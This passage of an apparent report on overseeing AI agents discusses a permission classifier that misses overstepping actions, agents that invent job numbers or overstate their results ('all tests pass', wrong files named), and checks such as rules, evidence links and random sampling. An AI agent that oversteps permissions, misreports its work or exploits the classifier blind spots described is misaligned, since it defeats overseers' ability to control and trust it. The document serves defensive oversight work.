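The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, which shifts the system from favouring neither approval nor refusal to favouring approval. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 cases of overstepping. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous, but it then found something that looked like permission and did not check whether the permission covered that action. Changes to the prompt did not fix this without doing more harm than good.

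Hiding the results also removes information that the classifier needs to check some actions. If an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier has no way to distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic has since restored some of this information in a safer form. It reported in August 2026 that software now looks up certain facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, and gives them to the classifier. After changes that mainly added such context, the share of artificial attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Because these facts come from the system, they give the classifier evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word. But engineers have to decide in advance which facts to look up.

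### Checking important effects by rule

Im's rule runs without a model, so it takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time, and persuasive wording doesn't change its result. The file reviews suggest another such rule, which is to compare the files the user named with the files the agent opened, according to the log. Smyth and colleagues made this comparison without a model, and it could accompany every report an agent delivers.

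Writing down what should happen takes work. For the customer-service agents, somebody has to state whether each type of request calls for a change to the database. That is much less work than specifying the correct final state of every booking, but the answer may depend on details of the case, such as the fare the customer paid. Rules also catch only the errors they cover. An agent can open every file and still overlook a defect, or make a permitted change to the wrong booking.

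A company could therefore use rules for the few effects that would be hard or impossible to undo, and leave the rest to a judge. Anthropic has adopted a version of this, although a model still applies the rules. Its classifier is supposed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address, whatever the user has said. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

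### Attaching the evidence to each claim

A report could also link its claims to evidence. In the logs that Im designed, software counts a step as done only if the entry points to a particular command, file or saved state. Under the same rule, an agent's report that "all tests pass" would link to the test run, and a claim without a link would appear as unsupported. The software should create the links from the log, because an agent that writes its own may get them wrong. The announcements that Lei and Lei checked named a file, and two named the wrong one.

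The link and its status need separate data fields because summaries and memory notes often drop the word "unverified". The same loss can happen when one agent gives work to another. The subagent receives the first agent's instruction where the user's request would normally be, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore reviews the task when the first agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

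This option requires changes to every program that stores or forwards a claim, and it fails if any of them discards the field. A link can show that a test ran and passed, but not that the test was good.

### Allowing "cannot verify" as a verdict

None of the judges in the OSReward and customer-service tests could answer that the evidence was insufficient. A third verdict would be useful if somebody then looked into the case, and a short calculation shows when that is worth doing. Let p be the probability that a report is true, A the cost of approving a false report, R the cost of rejecting a true one, and k the cost of a check that settles the matter. The average costs are then

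approve: (1 − p) × A

reject: p × R

check: k.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, approving a false report leads to two hours of repairs, and rejecting a true one leads to half an hour of repeated work. If a report is 95% likely to be true, approving it adds 6 minutes of work on average, so approval is the best choice. At 80%, approving and rejecting each add 24 minutes, so the 10-minute check is better. In the file reviews, a report that admitted no gap was 37% likely to follow a complete review. Rejecting such a report would add about 11 minutes and approving it about 76, so a check is still slightly better than rejecting.

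The answer changes if checking is slow. Labelling the OSReward runs took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run, including the second readings and reviews. With k at 47 minutes, a check is not worthwhile at any of these probabilities, so the overseer has to approve or reject without one. Making the log easier to check can therefore help as much as improving the judge. The calculation also needs a realistic value of p, and a judge that is confident about false successes will not flag them for checking.

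### Sampling reports for independent checking

A company that can't check every report can check some of them, chosen at random from those the judge approved. If a share f of the approved reports is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false report is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1.8%, the rate of severe overselling in the public coding sessions, 100 checks have an 84% chance of finding at least one case, and 165 checks have a 95% chance. The results also provide the labels needed to correct the judge's approval rate and can show that a new model has started making errors the judge misses.

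Sampling misses most false reports, though. If people check 5% of reports, about 95% of the false ones go through. A company can do better by always checking the most consequential reports and sampling the rest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also has some evidence that people pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference is large.

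Whoever checks an agent's work should read the log or the finished work before the agent's report. METR's researchers had to work largely from extracts that their analysts had chosen, and could not easily tell what the analysts had left out. A random sample drawn directly from the records avoids that problem, but someone has to read each sampled record closely enough to understand it.
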